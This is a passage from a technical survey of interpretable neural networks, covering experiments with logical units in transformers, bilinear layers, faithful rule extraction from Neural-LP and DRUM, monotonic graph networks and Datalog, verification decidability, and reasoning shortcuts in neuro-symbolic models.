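Some of the largest losses involved words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation nearby, so the network's explicit "not" did not help with negation in grammar. Oskin's explanation is that two GELU units provide two independent features, while a pair provides only A and one product, because its other output is A minus that product. Predicting ordinary text seems to need separate features more often than products.

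Each row of the table describes a single training run, and Oskin has not measured how much the grammar scores vary between runs. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the version with the volume control ranked first of the five after one epoch and last after two. This suggests that chance strongly affects these rankings.

It is also unclear whether forgetting caused the better grammar. The version without forgetting sets both γ and λ to 1, but with λ = 1 the formula for P becomes P_t = P_{t−1}, so P never changes. If the code follows the formula, that version lacked working averages as well as forgetting.

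### Logic that fades with text and appears with parity

Oskin searched the model without quantifiers for pairs that really use both operands. A pair passed if A was high for only a small share of tokens and B was high for some of those tokens and low for others. Fewer than ten of the 4,608 pairs passed, almost all in the first layer. In the clearest one, A is high for 8.5% of tokens. The "A and B" output picks out commas, full stops and words like "the", while the "A and not B" output picks out names such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". In 221 of the 257 active pairs in the first layer, B hardly distinguished between the tokens for which A was high.

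The average of A × B in the first layer fell from 0.195 at the first measurement to 0.134 after one epoch and 0.087 after two, but this is weak evidence that the logic faded during training. After one epoch, multiplying the average of A by the average of B gives 0.138, almost the same as the measured 0.134, and the two figures are close in the other layers too. The measure therefore mostly reflects how high A is on average, and it would fall if A were high less often.

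Oskin uses the same measure to argue that logic moves into deeper layers when the model has quantifiers. In that model's ninth layer, the measure rose from 0.008 to 0.014, but it reached 0.025 in the same layer of the model without quantifiers. The count of pairs that use both operands is firmer evidence, and it shows very little logic in the finished model.

To find out whether the task was responsible, Oskin trained small networks of the same units on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Logic helps directly with parity because for two bits the answer is "A and not B" plus "B and not A". With a single layer, the logical units reached 75% accuracy on strings of up to 8 bits, while GELU units did so only up to 6 bits.

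In 15 parity runs with 7 to 9 bits, accuracy stayed low for a while and then jumped. The share of units using both operands rose from 0.6% to 47.5% at the same moment. This fits Oskin's conclusion that training keeps as much logic as the task rewards. However, the comparison with the language model is imperfect because the parity networks were tiny and had no attention. In the language model, attention and the GELU units can do work that a parity network has to do with its logical units.

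### Units that anticipate "than" and "by"

The most readable units are quantifier units in the tenth layer. Oskin examined which tokens made M high, and which words the unit's output weights made more likely:

| M is high for | The unit predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives ("more", "rather") | "than" | M = 0.95 on "rather" |
| Passive participles ("made", "caused") | "by" | M = 0.72 on "made" |
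| Verbs of movement or change ("turning", "put") | "into" | M = 0.84 on "turning" |
| "Neither" and "either" | "nor" and "or" | M = 0.57 on "neither" |

Linguists call "more" a *licensor* of "than", because it makes "than" acceptable later in the sentence. The first unit in the table detects the licensor, with M averaging 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than". The memory then carries the signal forward with a half-life of 1.5 tokens, which suits Oskin's examples, where the predicted word comes one or two tokens after the licensor. In a phrase like "neither the manager of the team nor the players", little of the signal would be left when the model had to predict "nor", so it would have to rely on attention.

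All four detectors appeared in both versions with learned forgetting, which is some evidence that they are not accidents of one run, but they are still hand-picked examples. Oskin roughly estimates that a person could name the parts that hold about 2% of the model's parameters. Oskin ran causal tests only on units in the first layer, and so has not tested the detectors against the second half of Barez and colleagues' standard, which is that changing a number should change the model's behaviour.

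### Removing a unit and removing a direction

Oskin ran the causal tests on the pair that separates words like "the" from names. Removing the pair's output, or reversing its B, changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 (less than 0.1% in perplexity). The pair may be unimportant, or the model may rely on a feature that many units supply together. If 50 units each supplied 2% of the feature, removing any one of them would have hardly any effect.

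Oskin therefore removed the feature itself. A feature corresponds to a direction d in the layer's output, and the test replaces each output vector y with

y − (y · d) d

where d has length 1. This deletes everything that any unit in the layer contributes along d. The loss rose 148 times as much as it did for a random direction. For a pair that responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

An active readable unit in this model is therefore good evidence that the feature is present and that the model uses it. But that unit may not have caused the next word, and switching it off may not change the model's behaviour. Deleting a unit labelled with an unwanted concept might therefore have almost no effect.

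The figure of 148 is weaker evidence than it sounds. A random direction among 768 dimensions usually captures little of what a layer writes, so removing any heavily used direction would do much more damage than removing a random one, whatever its label. The location of the damage is more informative. For the boundary direction, the damage was 4.2 times as concentrated at sentence boundaries. For the other direction, it was only 1.6 times as concentrated at function words, so that direction probably carries other information as well.

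Removing all the logical units in the first layer had a much larger effect, multiplying the perplexity by about nine. This doesn't show that their logic matters, since most of those pairs barely use B. Oskin ran a control that removed equal numbers of GELU units, but from all the layers at once. By the end of the first epoch, removing those GELU units raised the loss by 4.63, nearly as much as removing all the logical units (5.16).

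Ordinary transformers have the same kind of redundancy. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction and found that the score of the predicted word fell by only about half the expected amount, because the remaining components changed their outputs and compensated for the rest. Often, two quite different small sets of components could each produce the same prediction alone. Tests that remove one unit at a time therefore tend to understate how important a unit's feature is, in models with or without logical units.

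### Training with more logic

A model with readable logic throughout would need more than a quarter of its feed-forward layers to be logical. Oskin tried larger shares, with one run for each:

| Logical share | Outcome in the first epoch (272,687 steps) |
|---|---|
| 25% | Finished |
| 50% | Finished, perplexity 21.6 |
| 75% | Diverged after about 136,000 steps |
| 90% | Diverged after about 24,000 steps |
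| 95% | Diverged after about 32,000 steps |
| 100% | Diverged after about 16,000 steps |

The runs above 50% trained normally at first, and then the loss suddenly shot up. Limiting the size of the layer's output only delayed this. Oskin suspects the cause is the weak gradients of products whose inputs are close to 0 or 1, which also hinder hardening. The perplexity of 21.6 at a 50% share may be due to bad luck rather than the logic, since one of the three failed runs of the ordinary transformer ended at the same figure.

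By September, Oskin had removed the limit by adding a training objective that keeps the content of the early layers at right angles to the final prediction and aligns the later layers with that prediction. Nobody has explained why the objective helps, but with it, a model whose feed-forward layers contained only logical units trained successfully in all eight runs, with perplexities from 19.23 to 19.43.

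Making the operands more decisive caused a different problem. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, used a penalty of v(1 − v) on each operand v, which is 0 when v is 0 or 1 and highest in between. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the operand's mean. An operand that is 1 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0. An operand that is always 0 also has a penalty of 0, and it tells a reader nothing. Under this penalty, only 2% of the feed-forward operands were both decisive and responsive to the input.

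A second penalty, on operands that vary too little, raised this to 25%. Letting each unit also learn its own blend of logic and GELU raised it to 78%. Even then, only 38.7% of the units had output weights that pointed to a recognizable category of words, so it is easier to make a unit decisive than to make its meaning identifiable. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), also by Oskin, applies sigmoids to the numbers that attention copies between tokens, and 44% to 62% of them became decisive and responsive.

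### Plain sigmoid units are just as readable

The September study also tested whether the units were readable because of the logic. Oskin used each unit's input weights to predict which tokens would activate it most, then compared the prediction with the tokens that actually did. A score of 0% means the prediction was no better than chance.

| Feed-forward units | Top 8 tokens | Top 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
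| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Plain sigmoid | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus (a smooth function that always rises) | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Logical pairs (operand A) | 78.8% | 82.8% |

The logical pairs did no better than plain sigmoids. GELU did worse because, for inputs below about −0.75, a larger input gives a smaller output. About 60% of the inputs in the trained model fall in that range, so the weights rank many tokens in the wrong order. Any function that always rises and never flattens out completely would fix this without clearly worsening perplexity, so "and" and "not" contribute little to readability in this sense.

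The logical units did have an advantage in editing. Oskin changed a unit's output weights to promote a chosen word. For the same gain in that word, the edit caused 5 to 20 times less disturbance elsewhere than in the GELU model, and also less than with plain sigmoids. This result is plausible because each output of a pair is active only under a combination of two conditions.

The September study comes closest to a replication of the June results, but it has the same author and used a model of the same size. It did not repeat the count of two-operand pairs or the search for grammar detectors.

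### Bilinear layers

A different group used a related method to make feed-forward layers readable. Their bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums, p and q, with no sigmoid or "not". The product isn't an "and", because two negative numbers also give a positive result. The advantage is that each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so the weights for any output form a table that shows how much each pair of inputs contributes.

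Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split this table into eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which turns the output into a sum of separate squares:

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The sum equals the original output exactly, and finding it takes only the weights, with no test data. A single product has two terms:

pq = ½ × ((p + q)/√2)² − ½ × ((p − q)/√2)²

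The two terms cancel if only p is active, but the first term is larger if p and q are both active and positive. A condition that needs two features therefore appears as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on simple stories. One of its features becomes active when a word like "not" coincides with an expectation of negative words such as "bad", and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The feature's two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with its activity. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75 for most features when they were active.

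Pearce and colleagues found the features with sparse autoencoders, extra networks they trained to split the model's activity into recognizable parts. These networks depend on test data, and the names of the features did not come from the weights. An eigenvector also does not necessarily have a single meaning. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that adding noise during training makes the results easier to interpret.

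In Oskin's parity test, one bilinear layer could handle only 2 bits, but four layers could handle 8, as many as the logical units could. Each extra layer can multiply the previous layer's products together, which doubles the number of bits in a single product.

Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched standard ones in language modelling when given equal training time, but did slightly worse when given equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a modified layer to close that gap while keeping the readable structure. The larger obstacle is that the method does not apply to existing models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that most deployed language models still use layers with a nonlinear function between the weights, which have no such table, so anyone who wants a bilinear model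 has to train it from scratch.

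## Proofs about extracted rules and formal verification

Measurements like Oskin's describe how a network behaved on the texts it was tested on. A proof can cover every input, including inputs far larger than any in training. For networks that output rules, the first thing to prove is that the rules match the network. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, point out that designers of such systems often claimed without justification that their rules "approximate" or "explain" the network. When researchers checked, the claim was usually false.

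### Sound, complete and faithful

A trained network M and a set of rules R both turn a list of known facts, D, into a list of conclusions. Let M(D) be the network's conclusions and R(D) be what the rules derive from D in one round. Then:

- R is *sound* for M if, for every D, everything in R(D) is also in M(D).
- R is *complete* for M if, for every D, everything in M(D) is also in R(D).
- R is *faithful* to M if it is both sound and complete.

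"Every D" includes databases of any size, about any objects. Most rules in this section are *Datalog* rules, which are Horn clauses without negation.

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A network predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "x has any disease that a symptom of x indicates" also implies that she has tuberculosis, which the network does not predict, so the rule is unsound. An incomplete set of rules might not imply that she has any disease, which would leave her doctor without an explanation.

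These definitions concern whether the rules match the network, not whether they are true of the world, so a sound rule can describe a mistake that the network makes consistently.

### How Neural-LP and DRUM score a conclusion

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns rules that follow a chain of relations from one object to another, like the grandparent rule. Neural-LP stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones and multiplies tables to follow a chain. It uses ordinary matrix multiplication instead of the minimums and maximums of the first section, so it counts paths. If Ann is connected to Cara through two different people, the product has a 2 in Ann's row and Cara's column.

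At each step of the chain, Neural-LP blends the tables of all the relations, using weights that sum to 1. (Further weights let it use shorter chains.) When the blended tables are multiplied out, the score for a pair of objects is

score(x, y) = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule × number of paths from x to y that fit it)

The weight of a rule is the product of the weights of its steps. Yang and colleagues used the network's scores to rank possible answers. Tena Cucala and colleagues added a threshold, and the network predicts the facts that score above it. To print rules, a program multiplies the step weights and lists the rules with the highest products. Yang and colleagues do not harden the weights, because they treat them as degrees of confidence in the rules, and the network keeps using all the weights.

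One product of blends can't represent every set of rules. Suppose a network has to learn that an uncle can be a mother's brother or an aunt's husband. It splits the first step's weight equally between "mother" and "aunt", and the second step's weight equally between "brother" and "husband". Each of the four combinations then has a weight of 0.25, including "mother's husband", who is usually the father rather than an uncle.

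DRUM, a successor by Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), adds up several such products, so one can learn "mother's brother" and another "aunt's husband". It can also follow relations backwards. People read the rules from both systems in order of confidence and marked the first one that looked wrong. DRUM produced more rules before the first one marked wrong. However, a rule can look right to a reader and still not describe what the network does.

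### Two paths at 0.4 each

Suppose a network has learned the following rule with a weight of 0.4, and its threshold is 0.5:

Diagnose(x, y) ← Contact(x, z) and Diagnose(z, y)

If Alice has had contact with one person who has flu, her score is 0.4 and the network predicts nothing. If she has had contact with two, Bob and Carol, there are two paths from Alice to flu, so her score is 0.8 and the network predicts that she has flu.

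| Contacts with flu | Score | Network's prediction | If the rule is printed | If it is not printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | No flu | Derives flu, so it is unsound | Derives nothing |
| Two | 0.8 | Flu | Derives flu | Derives nothing, so the rules are incomplete |

No Datalog program can match the network here. If a program derives Alice's flu from the facts about Bob and Carol, replacing "Carol" with "Bob" throughout the derivation keeps every step valid, because a Datalog rule can't require two of its variables to stand for different people. (If the program mentions Carol by name, the same argument works with someone it doesn't mention.) The new derivation uses only facts about Bob, so the program also derives Alice's flu from a single contact, which the network does not do. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved this for Neural-LP, using two paths that score 0.5 each and a threshold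 of 0.75. Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM.

Soundness alone is easy to guarantee by printing only the rules whose own weight is above the network's threshold. Each of these rules is sound because one matching path is enough to trigger the prediction and no other rule can lower the score. However, the printed rules derive few of the network's predictions. For Neural-LP, they often derived less than 3% on data from Freebase (a general database) and NELL (facts collected from the web), and typically 5% to 30% on data from WordNet (a dictionary database). For DRUM, they derived less than 7% on all 12 data sets tested. Part of the reason is that multiplication makes rule weights small. In a Neural-LP model with chains of up to three steps, a rule's weight can be a product of seven numbers, which is only 0.008 if each number is 0.5. Most predictions therefore come from many weak rules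 or paths adding up, and none of these rules is strong enough to be printed.

### Taking the maximum instead

Tena Cucala and colleagues repaired Neural-LP by replacing every sum with a maximum. Alice's score is then 0.4 whether she has had contact with one person with flu or fifty. In general, a fact's score equals the weight of the strongest rule that fits it, so the network predicts the fact exactly when some rule with a weight above the threshold applies. The system prints the rules whose weights are above the threshold, so the printed rules are faithful.

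In the repaired network, two contacts can't count as stronger evidence than one. It was still more accurate than the original on 9 of 12 benchmarks, but far less accurate on two of the WordNet ones (27% instead of 48%, and 17% instead of 46%). Half of the test facts in the four WordNet benchmarks were true, and both versions scored below 50% on all four, so neither was useful there.

Wang and colleagues took a different approach for DRUM, which was to keep the sums and print rules that can count. In the example, the faithful rule is

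Diagnose(x, y) ← Contact(x, z₁) and Diagnose(z₁, y) and Contact(x, z₂) and Diagnose(z₂, y) and z₁ ≠ z₂

The rules only need to cover small numbers of paths. With a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, two paths are always enough, so no rule about three is needed. Wang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds a faithful set of such rules for any DRUM model, but the algorithm has to consider every combination of chains. With 180 relations, as in one of the Freebase data sets, there are 129,960 possible chains of one or two steps, and so at least 2^129,960 combinations.

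They therefore suggest two methods that need less computation. One works on a single fixed database and outputs rules that are sound on every database and derive exactly the network's predictions on that one. The other restricts the model in one of two ways. SMDRUM takes maximums within each of its products but still adds the products together, so it can combine a few different chains as evidence. MMDRUM takes maximums throughout, so each of its rules is a single chain. It can't learn, for example, that x is a citizen of y if x was born in y and lives in y. The table gives each model's accuracy, and each of the first three rows is an average over four data sets.

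| Data | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 57.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| NELL | 72.2% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| WordNet | 75.3% | 66.6% | 58.1% |
| Family relationships | 90.2% | 90.4% | 93.1% |

Requiring faithful rules lowered the score by 17 points on WordNet and did not lower it on family relationships. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the F1 score, and by that measure the gap on WordNet is 10 points (66.7 versus 56.7). Extracting the rules for MMDRUM, or for DRUM on a fixed database, took less than three minutes in every case.

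One of the top rules from MMDRUM on the family data is

Brother(x, y) ← Brother(x, z) and Brother(z, y)

This reasonable-looking rule allows x and y to be the same person. If Al and Bob are brothers, it implies that Al is his own brother. Because the rules are faithful to the network and not merely plausible, we know that the network makes the same mistake for every pair of brothers in any database.

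Newer rule learners do not always have such guarantees. *GLIDR* (2025) gives path counting as a reason why rules from Neural-LP and DRUM can misdescribe the network, but its own extraction method is a heuristic that keeps the highest-weighted predicates in each position. No version of the heuristic worked best for all rules. One printed rule for "niece" was a compromise between the rules for an uncle's niece and an aunt's niece.

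### Graph networks that can only gain conclusions

Some graph neural networks are easier to reason about than Neural-LP, even though they have no built-in rules. Each layer computes an object's new vector by taking a weighted sum of its old vector and the pooled vectors of its neighbours, with separate weights for each relation, and then applying a non-decreasing function. If no weight is negative and the pooling is a maximum or a sum, adding a fact to the database never lowers any number in the network, so it can add conclusions but not remove them. Such a network is *monotonic*, as is every Datalog program.

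This makes it possible to prove a rule sound for databases of every size with a few small tests. Take the rule

AtRisk(x) ← Contact(x, z) and HasFlu(z)

We can test the rule that Contact(x, z) and HasFlu(z) imply AtRisk(x) by running the network on a database with only two people, p and q, and the facts Contact(p, q) and HasFlu(q). If the network predicts AtRisk(p), it will predict AtRisk for the corresponding person in every database where the body of the rule is true for two different people. This is because any such database contains a copy of those two facts, the network's predictions don't depend on names, and extra facts can't remove a prediction. A second test covers the case where x and z are the same person. A rule with three variables takes five tests, and one with four takes 15, because each way the variables can coincide or differ needs its own test. If any test fails, its database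 is a counterexample to the rule.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proves that every monotonic max-sum GNN is equivalent to some Datalog program with inequalities such as z₁ ≠ z₂. If the network pools only by maximum, the program needs no inequalities, and every Datalog program with tree-shaped rules is equivalent to some network of this max-only kind. Sums are more difficult because a node can have any number of neighbours. But the nonzero numbers inside a given network can't be arbitrarily small. For example, if each relevant neighbour adds at least 0.2 and the threshold is 1, five neighbours are always enough to reach it, so the rules never need to count further.

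### Why ordinary training produced no sound rules

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) is a standard network for databases of relations. Normal training gives it both positive and negative weights. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that sums over neighbours.

Negative weights let extra facts remove a conclusion. Suppose a network has learned that a country's capital is in that country. The fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada adds 1 to the score for "Ottawa is in Canada", and the threshold is 0.5. But training has also left a tiny negative weight, so each person born in Ottawa subtracts 0.01. With 50 births in the database, the score is 0.5, which just meets the threshold. With 51, the network no longer concludes that Ottawa is in Canada. The rule about capitals is therefore unsound,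 and so is any other Datalog rule with the same conclusion, because enough births will outweigh any evidence its body supplies.

Morris and colleagues call an output *unbounded* if some chain of relations can push it down without limit in this way. They proved that no Datalog rule for an unbounded output can be sound. To find these outputs, they tried 1,000 random combinations of properties and relations, since a single combination that pushes an output down proves that the output is unbounded.

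In every R-GCN trained normally, every output was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of these networks. This was true even when simple rules, such as "if R(x, y) then S(x, y)", had been planted in the data, and even for a network with 99.66% accuracy on data that consisted mostly of consequences of such rules. No unconditional Datalog rule can therefore truthfully explain these networks. The result does not show that they often fail in practice, because the theorem guarantees only that some number of extra facts will remove the rule's conclusion, and that number could be far larger than in any real database.

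The researchers then trained networks in which they set every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes the networks monotonic. "Exceptions" in the table means that some planted rules had a negated condition, such as "if R(x, y), and S(y, z) is not true, then T(x, y)". The last column gives the share of planted rules without negation that were sound for the monotonic network.

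| Data | Normal R-GCN | No negative weights | Planted rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, "R implies S" | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Freebase, "R implies S" | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetric relations | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| WordNet, "R implies S" and exceptions | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WordNet, longer rules and exceptions | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

When the rules had no exceptions, requiring soundness barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. When they had exceptions, it reduced accuracy by more than 20 points, because a monotonic network can't learn rules that contain "unless". High accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a network has learned a rule. The network in the second row was right 97.5% of the time, but 46% of the planted rules were unsound for it.

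A compromise did not work well. The researchers set small weights to zero until more than half of the outputs were monotonic, meaning they could only gain conclusions, and left the others free. On the fourth data set in the table, this gave 69.6% accuracy, with 30% of the planted rules sound. Requiring even one monotonic output reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 79.5%.

### Scores for pairs, and averages

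The R-GCN in that study could predict a relation only between two objects that already appeared together in some fact. Most systems avoid this limit by computing a vector for each object and then a score for each pair of vectors. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the earlier proofs to these systems. If the scoring function also has no negative weights, the whole system is monotonic, and the small tests for soundness still work. When the network pools by maximum, an equivalent Datalog program always exists.

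The shape of that program reveals a serious weakness. The body of each rule consists of one part about x and another about y, with no variable in common. So if the grandparent rule is sound for the network, a looser rule must be sound too, such as

Grandparent(x, y) ← Parent(x, z₁) and Parent(z₂, y)

This makes every parent a grandparent of everybody who has a parent, so Ann becomes the grandparent of Finn, who is from the other family. The theorems on expressiveness showed the same problem for networks with one vector per object, but here it applies to the exact rules of a trained system. Some scoring functions add other mistakes. DistMult, a popular one, gives the same score in both directions, so whenever it makes Ann the grandparent of Cara, it also makes Cara the grandparent of Ann.

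The program can also be too large to write out. For a network with two layers, 50 numbers per vector and 11 relations, the theorem allows rules that mention more than a million objects. Morris and colleagues instead checked short rules. For WordNet data with planted rules, they checked all 605 possible rules with one atom in the body and all 90,508 with two. For Freebase, they checked 162,000 rules with one atom, but there were too many rules with two atoms to check.

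With RESCAL, one of the better scoring functions, removing negative weights lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on data with planted "R implies S" rules. Of the planted rules, 60% were sound for the resulting monotonic network. On a standard Freebase benchmark, the same change raised accuracy from 58.8% to 91.0%. Part of that gain probably came from a badly placed threshold in the unrestricted network, which accepted 96.5% of the true facts in the test, but only 55% of the facts it accepted were true.

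Soundness is also uninformative if the network accepts nearly everything, because any rule is sound for a network that accepts every fact. With another scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible single-atom rules were sound for the monotonic network for NELL. That network accepted every true fact in the test and almost as many false ones.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over neighbours, a common default. Averaging breaks monotonicity even without negative weights. If Alice's only contact has flu, the average is 1, and adding healthy contacts can bring it arbitrarily close to 0. The rule "x is at risk if x has had contact with somebody who has flu" can therefore be sound only if a much cruder rule, such as "x is at risk if x has had contact with anybody", is also sound.

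Morris and Horrocks proved this for a broad class of monotonic rules. The sound rules all reduce to ones whose conditions cover only which properties x has and whether x has any neighbour through certain relations. When the network predicts relations between pairs, the rules can combine only relations between the same two objects, so they can't express "grandparent". Checking one of these rules takes a single run of the network on a tiny database. The theorem depends on the network predicting a fact when its score is at least the threshold, a detail that would hardly matter in practice. If the score had to be strictly above the threshold, the results would be entirely different, because a score can stay above the threshold however many healthy contacts are added, even though it converges to the threshold.

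In experiments, these networks did about as well without negative weights as with them, or better. Some of their sound rules were nonsensical, so here too the proofs revealed faults in networks that performed well on the test data.

### Which questions an algorithm can settle

A more basic question than soundness is whether any input makes a network give a particular answer. For example, showing that no input describing an emergency produces the answer "this patient needs no treatment" would be a safety guarantee.

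For an ordinary feed-forward network with a fixed number of inputs, this question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always settles it, but it is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponential time. For networks that accept worlds of any size, the question can be impossible to settle. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in some finite world. Simpler logics are decidable, and we can match them with the networks from the section on expressiveness:

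| Logic | Is a formula true in some finite world? | Networks that can compute every formula of this logic |
|---|---|---|
| Graded modal logic | Decidable, with a polynomial amount of memory | Graph networks |
| Two-variable logic with counting | Decidable, but can take exponential time or more | Graph networks with readouts |
| Three-variable logic | Undecidable | Neural Logic Machines of breadth 3 |

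An algorithm that decided the question for every network in the last column would also decide it for every formula in the first. So no algorithm can decide, for every Neural Logic Machine of breadth 3, whether any world makes it output "yes". The decidable rows don't show that the question is decidable for networks, because networks can also compute things outside these logics. A 2023 theorem shows that the question is undecidable for common graph networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size. It becomes decidable for networks that classify single nodes if each node can have only a limited number of neighbours.

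Transformers are no easier to verify. With unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide whether any text exists that makes a given transformer answer "yes". With a fixed number of bits per number, the question is decidable but can take exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for transformers with hard attention, deciding it can take an exponential amount of memory. Limiting the length of the text makes the number of cases finite, but there are still too many to check. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^573 texts of 128 tokens.

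Small symbolic worlds are an exception. Ten blocks can stand in 58,941,091 arrangements, so a computer could test a network's output for Clear on every one. Twenty blocks have about 3 × 10^20 arrangements, too many to check.

A single run is enough to check whether a monotonic graph network that pools by maximum can ever predict AtRisk. The input is a world with one object that has every property and stands in every relation to itself. No object in any other world can get a higher value for any output, because each of its neighbours contributes at most as much as the one object contributes to itself. So if the network does not predict AtRisk for that object, it never predicts it for any object.

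### Does explicit logic make proofs easier?

Some Neural-LP and DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program, even though both systems are built from logical rules. Monotonic graph networks contain no rules but have exact Datalog equivalents. The difference comes from the sign of the weights and the choice between sums and maximums. The Neural Logic Machine has truth tables and quantifiers, but the small tests for soundness don't work for it because its weights can be negative and adding an object can make its "for all" false.

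Explicit logic does make it easier to work out how errors pass through a known formula, which is why the proof about covered blocks in the first section was short. If every atom's value lies within known limits, a computer can calculate limits for the whole formula by passing them through each "and", "or" and "not", much as a Logical Neural Network does with its bounds. The resulting limits are always correct but can be loose when an atom appears more than once. Suppose p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then "p and not p", computed as a product, lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but a computer that treats p and "not p" as unrelated can conclude only that it lies between 0.16 and 0.36. In a large formula, such gaps can grow until the limits are useless.

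The simplest way to get a faithful explanation is to discard the network and run the printed program, as one can with a Differentiable Logic Machine after hardening. The program is then its own explanation, and the remaining question is how much accuracy was lost in hardening. But a program of explicit rules can still be hard to verify. If rules can refer to themselves, as the rule for Above does, no general algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs always give the same results.

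Restrictions make proofs easier by limiting what a network can do, but monotonicity also rules out some guarantees people are likely to want. A monotonic network given only the facts about which block is on which can't compute Clear, because if it outputs that a block is clear, it will still do so after someone puts another block on top. It also can't prevent two conclusions from occurring together. Suppose it recommends one drug to some patients and a second drug, dangerous when combined with the first, to others. If a patient's record contains all the facts that led to both recommendations, the network will recommend both drugs. A separate program would have to check the output and block the combination, and that program would need the explicit "not" that the monotonic network lacks.

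## Tests of whether the atoms mean what their names say

A proof that a rule is sound does not depend on what its atoms are called. Suppose someone proves that a driving program outputs "stop" whenever its atom Pedestrian is true. If the vision network sets Pedestrian to true for red lights and not for people, the proof is still correct, but it does not guarantee that the program stops for people. How much a reader can infer from a rule therefore depends on where its atoms come from.

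In the blocks world and the family trees, atoms such as On(a, b) are part of the input. Whoever recorded the facts decided what On means, and training can't change it. If the records are correct, a sound rule describes how the network treats blocks that are actually on top of one another.

Training does not name the atoms it creates in hidden layers. If a printed program defines such an atom in terms of the input atoms, as the grandparent program defines Link, a reader can replace its name with the definition. If nobody has found a definition, as with the atoms inside FOLNet, any name given to the atom later is a guess, and so is any reading of a rule that relies on that name.

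Named atoms can have the wrong meanings when a network has to predict them from images or text. A person writes the rules and chooses the names, but training sets the values, usually from examples that give only the final answer. The rules show exactly how the answer depends on the number called Pedestrian, but someone has to check on labelled images whether that number tracks pedestrians. A network that reaches right answers through correct rules, but from atoms with the wrong meanings, has learned a *reasoning shortcut*.

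### XOR with every bit reversed

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and passes its readings to a fixed rule that computes XOR correctly. The training examples consist of pictures and right answers, with no labels for the digits. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still classify everything perfectly:

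| Picture | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

More examples of the same kind would not help, since the table already covers every possible pair.

If the network applies one reader to each digit separately, there are only four possible readers: the correct one, the reversed one, "always 0" and "always 1". The last two make every XOR 0, so only the first two fit the data. A network that reads both digits together can read each of the four pairs as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on these shortcuts, calculate that 16 of the 256 fit the data, because each pair can be read as itself or as the other pair with the same XOR.

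The same kind of counting shows what extra information would do:

| Training information | Readings that fit, digits separate | Readings that fit, digits together |
|---|---|---|
| XOR answers only | 2 | 16 |
| XOR, and digit labels for one pair | 1 | 8 |
| XOR, and a second task: are both digits 1? | 1 | 4 |
| XOR, and digit labels for all four pairs | 1 | 1 |

For the separate reader, a single 0 labelled as 0 excludes the reversal. The second task also excludes it, because a reversed reader would answer "yes" to 0 0. For the joint reader, each labelled pair only halves the options. Even after the second task, it can still confuse 0 1 with 1 0, because they have the same answer in both tasks.

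### When a false reading fits the data

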